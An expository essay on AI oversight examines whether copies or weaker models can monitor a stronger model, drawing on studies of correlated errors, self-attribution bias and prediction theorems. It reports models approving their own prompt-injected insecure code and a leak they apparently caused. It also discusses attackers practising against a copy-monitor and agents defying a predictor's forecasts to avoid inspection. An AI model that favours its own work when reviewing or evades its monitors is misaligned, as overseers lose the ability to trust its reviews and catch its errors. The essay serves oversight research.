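*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false agreement" for when two checkers accept the same false claim. Neither checker objects, so nobody knows there is a problem to investigate.

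The rate of false agreement follows from three numbers. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each checker accepts. For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first checker accepts it and 0 if not, and define E₂ in the same way for the second checker. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only if both accept the claim, so the false-agreement rate FA is the average of this product. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

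FA = *p*₁·*p*₂ + Cov(E₁, E₂).

The covariance is the correlation ρ between the two checkers' errors multiplied by their standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)). Therefore

FA = *p*₁·*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)·*p*₂(1−*p*₂)).

Suppose each checker accepts 10% of false claims. The first term is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the square root is 0.09.

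| Error correlation ρ | False claims that both accept | Share of the first checker's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 1% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 (perfect copies) | 10% | 0% |

A developer can reduce false agreement by finding checkers that differ more or are more accurate. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the rate of false agreement from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates from 10% to 8% has the same effect.

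When a claim must pass two checkers, they accept no more false claims than the better one would alone, however correlated their errors are. Requiring a copy's approval as well as the original's therefore never lets more bad actions through. But the copy may block some good actions, and people may relax their other checks because two approvals look like stronger evidence than they are.

### Rating fresh work in the same conversation

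Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how much it matters whether the reviewer starts in a new context. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions for correctness or risk, and varied where the action appeared. In two formats, the model wrote code and rated it, either in the same reply or in its next one. In the baseline, the code appeared in a user's message in a new context.

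For code, the researchers ran tests to find out which pieces worked. They then calculated how likely a model was to rate a working piece above a faulty one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when the model rated its own code in its next reply, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. The models mainly overrated the faulty code.

The bias also affected judgements of risk. In one setting, the models had followed malicious instructions hidden in the files and written insecure code. They were five times as likely to approve this code when the conversation presented it as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 after apparently leaking it itself. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

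Telling a model in a new context "you wrote this" did not produce the bias. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, no matter who the prompt named as the author. The bias arises when the code appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and it is usually strongest when the model actually wrote it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's code in the same formats, the separation stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the problem completely.

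This bias is easy to avoid by using a copy in a new context. Anthropic does not do this when it has Claude assess a conversation immediately after replying, although Khullar and colleagues did not test assessments of user misuse.

### Errors that survive a new context

Copies do much worse on some other tasks than the fresh copy that achieved a near-perfect separation of 0.99. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a new context and without being told which model had produced them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were.

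The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own as when it was another model's. For example, a model that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70% of its own at a ratio of 2.32, and 90% at a ratio of 8.53.

A model may miss an error because seeing a plausible answer sways its judgment. Jin and colleagues tested this by having the model solve the problem again without seeing the earlier answer. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. Hiding the answer removes one source of bias, but the model still uses the same weights that produced the error.

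Asking the model a narrower question, about only the point where two answers disagree, worked better. For example, if the first answer says that a shadow is in the left lung and the second says the right, the model is asked which side the shadow is on, without seeing either answer. This kind of check withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones. It can't catch a mistake that appears in both answers, because it is used only when they disagree.

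The models were small and the task was hard. The judges accepted 71% of wrong answers overall, and in a separate comparison that rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general image questions than on medical ones. Checking an answer about a scan also takes much the same skill as producing it, which isn't true of every task.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of task, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. It measured the gain in accuracy from using a checker. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked another model in the same family, and largest when they checked a model from a different family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more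 closely resembled the solver's.

Besides shared blind spots, another possible reason is that the strongest models in the study had often checked their work already, leaving fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of solutions from two older model families.

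Checkers helped most on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, because the checker only has to look for repeated digits. On factual questions, the checker needs the knowledge that the solver lacked, and a copy of the solver lacks it too.

### What a copy can do with tools

A copy can check work with tools as well as with what it already knows. Zhang and colleagues let copies open source files, recompute figures and run code. They used five benchmarks of long office and programming tasks that involve producing reports, spreadsheets or software. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted every task ten times. Other instances of the same model then tried to pick out or assemble the best result. The table gives average scores across the benchmarks.

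| What the copies did | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average single attempt) | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Read all ten attempts and picked one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Picked one with the help of tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Followed the full procedure and picked one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Followed the full procedure and also revised it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| For comparison: best of the ten, chosen by the benchmark's own grading | 62.7 | 63.1 |

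A copy that only read the attempts added almost nothing for Gemini and one point for Claude. With tools, the gain rose to about two points. In the full procedure, one instance investigates claims on which the ten attempts differ, another looks for errors in claims that all ten share, and a third weighs their findings. The instances also receive a list of checks written by people, such as whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. With revision, the full procedure beat a single attempt by more than six points for both models.

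The same experiments show that agreement between copies is weak evidence that an answer is right. On one benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, Zhang and colleagues examined 917 claims on which all ten of Claude's attempts agreed, and 34% were wrong according to the benchmark's grading. Disagreement was more useful, because at least one attempt was right on 74% of the 775 disputed claims, though the most common answer was right on only 47%.

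The copies therefore helped most where the attempts differed. When the procedure had to pick one attempt, it gained 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts disagreed and 0.6 points where all ten gave the same answer. The instance that challenged shared claims never rejected a correct claim that all ten attempts had made. But in about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked an intermediate result, found it correct and stopped before the step with the mistake.

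The gains are good evidence that copies can be worth using as reviewers. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used no other model as a reviewer, so the gains aren't evidence that copies are the best choice.

### Would a different model do better?

Models from different companies, the natural alternative to copies, also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

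Shared errors distort the scores that one model gives another. A judge that uses its own answers to mark another model will mark shared mistakes as correct, and will mark the other model down where that model is right and the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated better ones. A deterministic copy that marked its original this way would give it full marks.

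Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how often two models give the same answer beyond what the models' accuracy would predict. All nine judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate.

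Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models of varying ability and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Both studies used models that are long outdated, so the correlation among today's best models could be different, and it is higher if the trend has continued.

A large panel does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges. With *k* judges and an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

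*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent votes, which comes to 2.18 for these nine. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced less than one. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes. Perfect copies, with a correlation of 1, are worth one vote however many there are.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves a related limit. If 10% of a system's claims are false, and all its critics share a blind spot that covers 30% of those errors, then at least 3% of the claims are errors that adding more of these critics won't catch. Getting below 3% requires something new, such as another source of evidence, independent training data or a formal proof.

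Gorbett and colleagues found that models from different families made less correlated errors than models from the same family, but wrongly agreed on false claims about as often. They tested 15 open models from five families on a fixed set of true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. False agreement fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

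The formula explains why the benefit was so small. When the researchers limited the first comparison to families with at least two models, the *p*₁·*p*₂ term contributed 4.9 percentage points within families and 5.1 across them, while the correlation term contributed 4.9 and 3.8. Choosing a model from a different family lowered only the correlation term, by about one point, whereas false agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer therefore has to measure the particular pair, because knowing which companies made the models is little help.

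This seems to conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues that checkers from other families help most. But Lu and colleagues had models check answers that a model had produced, while Gorbett and colleagues used claims from existing datasets and note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. They also compared related models rather than exact copies. Their result is a reason to doubt that a checker is independent just because it has a different brand name, but it doesn't show how much worse an exact copy would be.

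### Theorems about clones and self-awareness

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey theorems about the limits of AI in *Impossibility Results in AI* and add some of their own, including one about clones and one about self-awareness. They describe their proofs as sketches, and neither theorem settles whether a copy of a model can oversee it well.

According to the theorem about clones, if someone accidentally copies a self-interested agent, neither copy can perfectly control the other. An agent is self-interested in this sense if its reward depends only on information private to it. For example, if a robot's only goal is to keep its own battery full, it and its copy would compete for a single charger.

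The example is convincing, but the general conclusion does not follow. Brcic and Yampolskiy define control as the ability to influence another system to bring about the states one wants. A robot that holds the key to the charger can influence the other robot a great deal, whatever the other wants. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that one clone could gain control in some circumstances, and they don't say what would make control perfect. The example still supports the more modest claim that copies with identical code can have different interests if their goals refer to themselves. Two copies that both want a company's records to stay intact have no such conflict.

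A conflict of interest between two copies does not make one a bad reviewer of the other, because a copy that gains by exposing the other's mistakes has a reason to look for them. Some researchers worry instead that copies might favour one another on purpose. Khullar and colleagues distinguish this from the unintended bias they measured.

The result on self-awareness starts from the claim that no process can be aware of itself, where being aware of something means observing it and having a predictive model of it. The argument is that a process aware of itself would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on forever, which would take infinite resources. But Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can describe itself without such a regress. The claim is right if awareness requires a complete record of the process's current state, because that record could not fit inside the process.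 But Brcic and Yampolskiy allow the model to be simpler than the process, and a simple enough model can fit inside it.

They use this claim to derive the theorem that every agent contains some process it is unaware of. If every process has another process that is aware of it, they treat a connected group of processes as one larger process, which by the earlier claim can't be aware of itself. The theorem is therefore only as well supported as the claim, though an agent with limited resources plausibly can't monitor everything it does while doing it. A copy avoids this difficulty because it can read a record of the target's work after the target has finished. Wolpert's theorem that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other is more rigorous, but it limits what the devices can predict about each other's answers, not how well one can review the other's work.

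### When is a copy worth having as overseer?

A copy is clearly worth considering when the alternative is no review at all. Choosing between a copy and a different model that costs about the same is harder. Suppose the target and its copy each accept 10% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.6. Both would then accept the same 6.4% of false claims. A different model that accepts 20% of false claims is a much worse checker on its own, but it would share fewer errors with the target than the copy does if their error correlation were below about 0.37.

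To find out whether a copy is good enough for a particular use, researchers would need to test it on real work. They could collect a model's finished tasks and use tests or expert review to establish which contain errors. A fresh copy of the model, another model from the same developer and an equally accurate model from a different developer would each review the tasks, once by reading alone and once with tools. The researchers would then compare how many errors each reviewer caught while rejecting the same share of good work. If the copy with tools caught about as many errors as the other developer's model, the developer could use the copy without running a second model. If the other developer's model caught many more, the copy would be a poor substitute wherever such a model was available.

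How well a copy catches the model's errors probably depends on the task. A copy should come closest to matching an outside reviewer when a tool can settle the question, such as by recomputing a total. It should do worst when finding the error requires knowledge that the original model lacked.

Developers often don't know which of a system's claims are false, but they can still detect some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues give both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. For the models' text answers, this method found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. It can't find errors when both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one, as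 two copies with the same mistaken belief would.

The comparison should also include tasks that an attacker has tampered with. A reviewer's average error rate is a poor guide to how often it will fail when an attacker searches for the cases it gets wrong. If the reviewer is a copy of the target model, an attacker with access to the target can practise on it, because the two have the same weights.

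## Can a weaker system forecast a stronger one?

An attacker can practise on a copy of a model because the copy has the same weights. Similarly, a target much stronger than its predictor may be able to run the predictor to find out what it will forecast. Two theorems make this precise, where "weaker" means having a shorter program in one and less computing time in the other.

### Every predictor fails on a sequence about as simple as itself

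*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers predictors that receive a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and forecast the next digit. They have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it made before. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same forecasts.

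For any predictor *p*, we can write a program that generates a sequence of 0s and 1s on which *p* is always wrong. The program runs *p* on the digits so far, writes the opposite of its forecast, and repeats. For example, if *p* forecasts whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie, the program generates 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

| Digits so far | *p*'s forecast | Next digit |
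|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010…, which a child could continue, but *p* gets every digit wrong.

The program that generates the sequence consists of *p* and a few instructions for reversing its forecasts, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than *p*. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of roughly *n* or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence built to contradict it would also have a complexity below *n*, and the predictor would fail to learn it. Legg also proves that there is a predictor with complexity only slightly above *n* that can learn all of these sequences.

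Randomising does not help *p* much. The program can estimate how likely *p* is to forecast each digit and write the less likely one, so *p* does no better than a coin toss. This is consistent with Foster and Vohra's result, since calibration doesn't require predicting digits better than chance.

The theorem applies only to predictors that have to learn every sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can learn particular sequences that are far more complex than itself. If a sequence repeats the same million random bits forever, any program that generates it must be about a million bits long, but a short program that looks for repetition will eventually forecast it perfectly. A very large AI model could likewise behave in regular ways that a small predictor can learn.

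Legg also describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to reach, which includes practically any sequence a real computer could produce. It tries all programs of up to *n* bits and uses one that fits the digits so far. This is hopelessly slow, because after 100 digits it would have to run about 2^101 programs for up to 2^101 steps each, which could total more than 10^60 steps. For real systems, then, lack of time limits a predictor more than the length of its program does.

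### A machine with more time can contradict a weaker one

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the time hierarchy theorem in *On the computational complexity of algorithms* (1965). The theorem compares machines by how many steps they may take on an input of *n* characters. The basic idea, as Rao explains in *Lecture 5* (2024), is that a machine with more resources can simulate every machine that needs fewer and, for each one, give the opposite answer on some input.

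Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, constructs such a machine, S. Its input is the text of some machine M followed by padding (extra characters that only lengthen the input).

1. S runs M on this whole input for a limited number of steps.
2. If M answers yes within the limit, S answers no. Otherwise S answers yes.

Suppose a weaker machine W could forecast S's answer to every input. We give S the text of W followed by padding. If there is enough padding, S has time to run W to the end on this input and give the opposite of W's forecast, which makes the forecast wrong.

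S needs more time than W because running another machine from its text takes extra steps. To run *T* steps of W, S takes about *T* × log *T* steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on W. Suppose that on an input of *n* characters, W may take *n*² steps and S may take *n*³. For an input of 1,000 characters, W has a million steps and S has a billion. S needs about 20 million steps multiplied by the constant, so it finishes if the constant is below about 50. If the constant is larger, S still has enough time when the input is long enough.

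The program D was built around one predictor, and another predictor could forecast it correctly. S is a single target that every predictor in the weaker class gets wrong on inputs containing that predictor's text. This is close to what Scriven wanted, except that a predictor with enough extra time can forecast S by running it.

W cannot do the same to S, because it would run out of time before it finished running S. W could contradict S's forecast only if somebody gave it that forecast.

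The theorem shows that a stronger system can contradict a weaker one, but not that it will. Another machine with *n*³ steps might always answer yes, and then anyone could forecast it. Even an AI agent that could run its predictor would need a reason to do the opposite of the forecast. An agent writing a sales report normally has no such reason. An agent trying to avoid detection might have one, but only if the developer uses the forecasts to decide what to inspect or allow.

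### Could an agent use its predictor to skip its own deliberation?

In an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that highly intelligent agents may be unpredictable even if they are not trying to defeat anyone's forecast. They are concerned with safety predictors, which forecast whether an AI system's behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

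1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety predictor existed for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects how safely it behaves.
3. Therefore no such predictor can exist.

They defend the second premise by claiming that a safety predictor would forecast the results of such deliberation, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that a safety predictor must be simpler than the agent it makes predictions about.

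The first premise rests on the intuition that you can't know what you will decide until you have weighed the reasons. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that someone with a detailed enough record of your brain could predict whether you will choose pasta or ratatouille. They think you couldn't save time by using the same method on yourself, because the calculation would take far more work than the decision.

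This intuition is much weaker when the forecast concerns only one feature of the decision. We can know that a chess program's next move will be legal before it has evaluated any moves, because it considers only legal ones. A safety predictor needs this kind of certainty about harm. Developers could try to build agents that have no harmful options. One could object that such agents aren't deliberating about harm at all, but then the argument would not apply to them.

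It is also not obvious why an agent shouldn't skip its deliberation when it can forecast the result. Suppose a program adds numbers by counting and then learns column addition. It can now get the same result without counting, so it has simply become faster. A contradiction arises only if the agent responds to the forecast by doing something other than what was forecast.

The argument also doesn't work against predictors that give probabilities. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede this, because people often predict their own decisions with confidence, such as not having ice cream for dinner. So at most the argument rules out provable safety. They reply that the stakes are too high to accept a probability without a provable margin of error. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970. They take it to imply that anything that controls a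 system well must have the same structure as the system, so an AI's controller would be about as complex as the AI and just as hard to predict. But a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady without modelling the movement of the air. A controller only has to track what matters for the outcome it controls, and nobody knows how much that is for an advanced AI agent.

Another response is to withhold the predictor from the agent, or the agent's own code, which the predictor needs as input. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this ad hoc, since nobody knows how to build a system that can learn almost anything except certain fairly simple things. Their worry is reasonable if the agent could rediscover the predictor by thinking, but less so if the predictor works from the agent's weights or activations. The agent would then need access to those data as well, and a language model can't ordinarily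 read its own weights.

The claim that a predictor must be simpler than the agent it predicts confuses a short program with a fast one. Legg's short predictor is simple enough for an agent to run, but so slow that the agent would finish deliberating first. Developers can also use more computing time to forecast a decision than the agent uses to make it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a safety predictor could be more complex than its target, but worry that it might then be a general intelligence that needs its own predictor. Their argument is convincing only for a predictor that is quick, certain and available to an agent that might defy it, and Scriven's paradox already covers that case.

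### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

Prediction can also fail between equals that aren't trying to prove each other wrong. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, study a version of Matching Pennies in which the players do not know each other's tastes. Ann and Bea play once a day. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bea wins if they differ. The loser buys the winner a treat that depends on which sides they chose. When Bea wins, she gets a Coke if Ann chose heads and a bag of chips if Ann chose tails.

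Suppose Ann wants to match Bea's choice, and Bea wants to avoid a match. If Ann expects Bea to choose tails, Ann will certainly choose tails. If Bea is good at predicting Ann, Bea expects this and chooses heads, so Ann's forecast is wrong. Both players can forecast well only if at least one of them is choosing at random.

But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options look equally good. Suppose Bea values a Coke at 1, chips at 1.2 and having to buy Ann a treat at −1. Then she is indifferent only if she thinks the probability that Ann will choose heads is exactly 11/21. By any given day, the game can have gone only finitely many ways, so Bea's method of learning can have produced only finitely many forecasts. If her tastes were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that any of those forecasts would make her indifferent is zero.

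This argument assumes that the players don't plan ahead. Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who do, whatever method they use to learn from each other's actions. In a class of such games, if the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other. According to the abstract, the forecast probabilities are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

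A better learning method would not solve this, because the players act on their forecasts and see each other's moves. An outsider who only watches has an easier forecasting task. For example, if each player in a game like Matching Pennies assumes that the other will choose heads as often as in the past, the long-run frequencies of their choices settle at an equilibrium. The outsider could forecast those frequencies even while the players kept mispredicting each other's next move.

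The theorem assumes strict rationality, so it does not cover players who choose at random when two options are nearly equal, but it holds whatever the players believe at the start. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a grain of truth about each other's strategies. So in almost all of these games, at least one player's beliefs lack that grain of truth. John Nachbar had already argued that the condition is hard to meet in games like this one. A monitor that changes its rules whenever it expects a certain kind of attack, and a target that adapts to each change, would be in much the same position as Ann and Bea.

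### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

If you could always forecast the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you could play as well as it did by making the moves you forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general point Vinge's principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a character far more intelligent than himself. The principle is about what a weaker predictor can do in the time available. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper, which is true but would take far too long.

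Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they could still expect it to win. *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as a program gets better at chess, we become less sure of its next move and surer of the result. *Belief in Intelligence* compares this to a friend driving you to the airport in an unfamiliar city, when you can predict where you will end up but not which turns your friend will take.

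Yudkowsky illustrates the point with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose that at each turn you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas if RandomBlue makes one, it has probably blundered. Your forecast of the result is therefore based on knowledge that isn't included in your move probabilities.

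*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) applies the principle to self-improving agents, which have to reason abstractly about their smarter successors. The paper points out that the usual expected-utility model of a rational agent doesn't reflect this kind of reasoning. The proof-based agents that failed to approve their own copies were an attempt to model it.

Forecasts of this kind require knowing what the target is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that developers of trained systems don't know the goal. They imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a maze. It may instead have learned to prefer red ground, and if it later gets some red paint, it may paint every surface it can reach. Finding out which goal a system learned already requires predicting what it will do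 in new situations, so we can't rely on knowing the goal to make those predictions.

Some broad forecasts do not depend on the target's goal. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The program has no means of doing so. It is much harder to list what an agent that can use the internet is unable to do.

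### What past behaviour reveals about new situations

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much a developer can learn about a system's goals and beliefs by watching it for a long time. The paper assumes that the system acts on a model of what causes what, that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in its training environment, and that the system chooses whatever it expects to work best. The observer sees the decisions and their results, but not the model.

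In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call old and new. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell which type a patient is.

| Type | Blood pressure | Does the old treatment work? | Does the new treatment work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | No | Yes |
| 2 | Unhealthy | No | Yes |
| 3 | Unhealthy | Yes | No |
| 4 | Healthy | Yes | Yes |
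| 5 | Unhealthy | No | No |

The new treatment works for 60% of patients and the old one for 40%, so the AI chooses the new one. Now suppose its patients also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. But the AI has no data on how the other three types would respond to either treatment with healthy blood pressure, so it could believe various things about them. The table gives two possibilities.

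| Situation | Old treatment works | New treatment works | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug | 40% | 60% | New |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | New |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | Old |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

An observer can rule out a choice only if its best case is worse than the worst case for some alternative. Here the old treatment's best case is 80% and the new treatment's worst case is 40%, so the observer cannot rule out the old one. Suppose instead that 90 out of 100 patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that the new treatment worked for 80 of those 90 and the old one for 40. Even if the new treatment failed for all of the other ten and the old one worked for all of them, the new treatment would have worked for 80 patients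 and the old one for 50, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose the old one.

Bellot and colleagues prove that for changes like this, which fix a known variable at a known value, the bounds are exact. If their condition doesn't rule out a choice, that choice is the best one under some model that fits the data. A more powerful observer with the same data would therefore do no better. Different data helps, such as the agent's behaviour in several training environments. If the agent learns that part of its environment has changed but nobody specifies how, past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

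Behaviour reveals even less about some of the agent's other beliefs. The observer can never infer whether the agent believes its decisions would have been the same for someone of another sex or race. The observer can partly narrow down the agent's beliefs about harm. In the example without the second drug, the share of patients the AI believes would be worse off with the new treatment than with the old could be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

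Relaxing the assumptions makes the forecasts vaguer. With the second drug, the AI's estimate of the new treatment's advantage lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, the range in one calculation widens to between −55 and +88. The range also widens if the AI's goal is closely related, but not identical, to the one the observer has in mind. If the relationship between the two goals is unknown, as with the robot and the red paint, the observer can infer nothing from past behaviour about what the AI will do.

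*General agents contain world models* (2025) supports the assumption that capable agents have a model of their environment. It proves that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals must have such a model encoded in its behaviour. The proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, and it doesn't establish how the agent uses the model.

### Finding the boundary

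Suppose a small model has to forecast how a much stronger agent will handle a thousand programming tasks. It could reasonably try to forecast how many tasks the agent will complete and which kinds it will find hardest. It could also reasonably try to forecast some things the agent won't do, such as send email from a computer with no network connection. It could not expect to write out the agent's code in advance, because a model that could do that could do the tasks itself, though it might be able to check the code afterwards. Forecasts of results and averages are most reliable if the tasks resemble earlier ones and the agent doesn't react to the forecasts.

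Researchers could measure how well weaker systems forecast a stronger one by having predictors of different strengths forecast the same agent's next action, the result of each task, and how often some behaviour occurs across all the tasks. Weaker predictors should do worse on the next action. If Yudkowsky is right, they should lose much less accuracy on results, at least where the agent's goal is clear. If accuracy on results and frequencies fell as steeply as accuracy on the next action, that would support Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who suspect a general trade-off between a system's intelligence and its predictability.

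The researchers could then give the agent the predictor's program and reward it for proving the forecasts wrong. If accuracy dropped only when the agent had enough time to run the predictor, the cause would be the one behind the time hierarchy theorem, that a system with enough time can run a predictor and then do the opposite of what it forecasts. The researchers could also give the agent the program and the time but no reward for contradicting the forecasts. If accuracy still dropped, and the agent's records showed that it ran the predictor and then changed its plans, that would be evidence that a strong agent may act against a weaker predictor's forecasts even when it isn't rewarded for doing so.

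## Can a weaker monitor check what it cannot forecast?

A small model that couldn't write a stronger agent's code in advance might still be able to check the finished code. Factoring is a simple example. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes a single multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can take an enormous amount of computing, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second. The checker doesn't need to predict which factors the finder will produce. It doesn't need to trust the finder either, because wrong factors give the wrong product.

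Computer scientists describe the difference between answering a question and checking an answer with two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions where a computer can check evidence for a yes answer in polynomial time. "Can these parcels all fit in that van?" is in NP, because a packing plan proves that they can. Most researchers believe that some NP questions take far longer to answer than to check, but nobody has proved it.

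A weaker monitor may have evidence to check for only one of the two possible answers. For example, nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that a set of parcels will not fit in a container. A reviewer can show that a program has a flaw by pointing to it, but cannot show in the same way that it has none. On some tasks, such as reading medical scans, checking an answer is not much easier than producing one.

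### Questioning a prover that may lie

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but the verifier will very probably reject a false one, whatever the prover replies.

One such method, the sum-check protocol, checks the total of a formula's values over every combination of 0s and 1s for its variables. For example, *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy* has the values 0, 1, 2 and 6, so its total is 9. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 combinations, too many for the verifier to add up, but the verifier can still check the prover's total by fixing one variable at a time.

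1. The prover claims that the total is 9. It also states how the sum over *y* depends on *x*, which is *s*(*x*) = 5*x* + 2.
2. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = 2 + 7 = 9.
3. The verifier picks a random value for *x* from a large range, such as 10. The prover must now justify *s*(10) = 52, a claim with one variable fewer.
4. The prover states that with *x* = 10 the formula becomes *t*(*y*) = 32*y* + 10. The verifier checks that *t*(0) + *t*(1) = 52 and picks a random *y*, such as 4. It then calculates *g*(10, 4) for itself and gets 138, which matches *t*(4).

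Suppose the prover falsely claims a total of 10. It has to send a false line in step 1, because the true one gives 9. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if the verifier picks *x* from a million values, the false line will almost certainly give a false value at *x*. The prover has to defend that value in the next round, and so on until the verifier calculates *g* and finds the mismatch. A formula with 100 variables takes 100 rounds.

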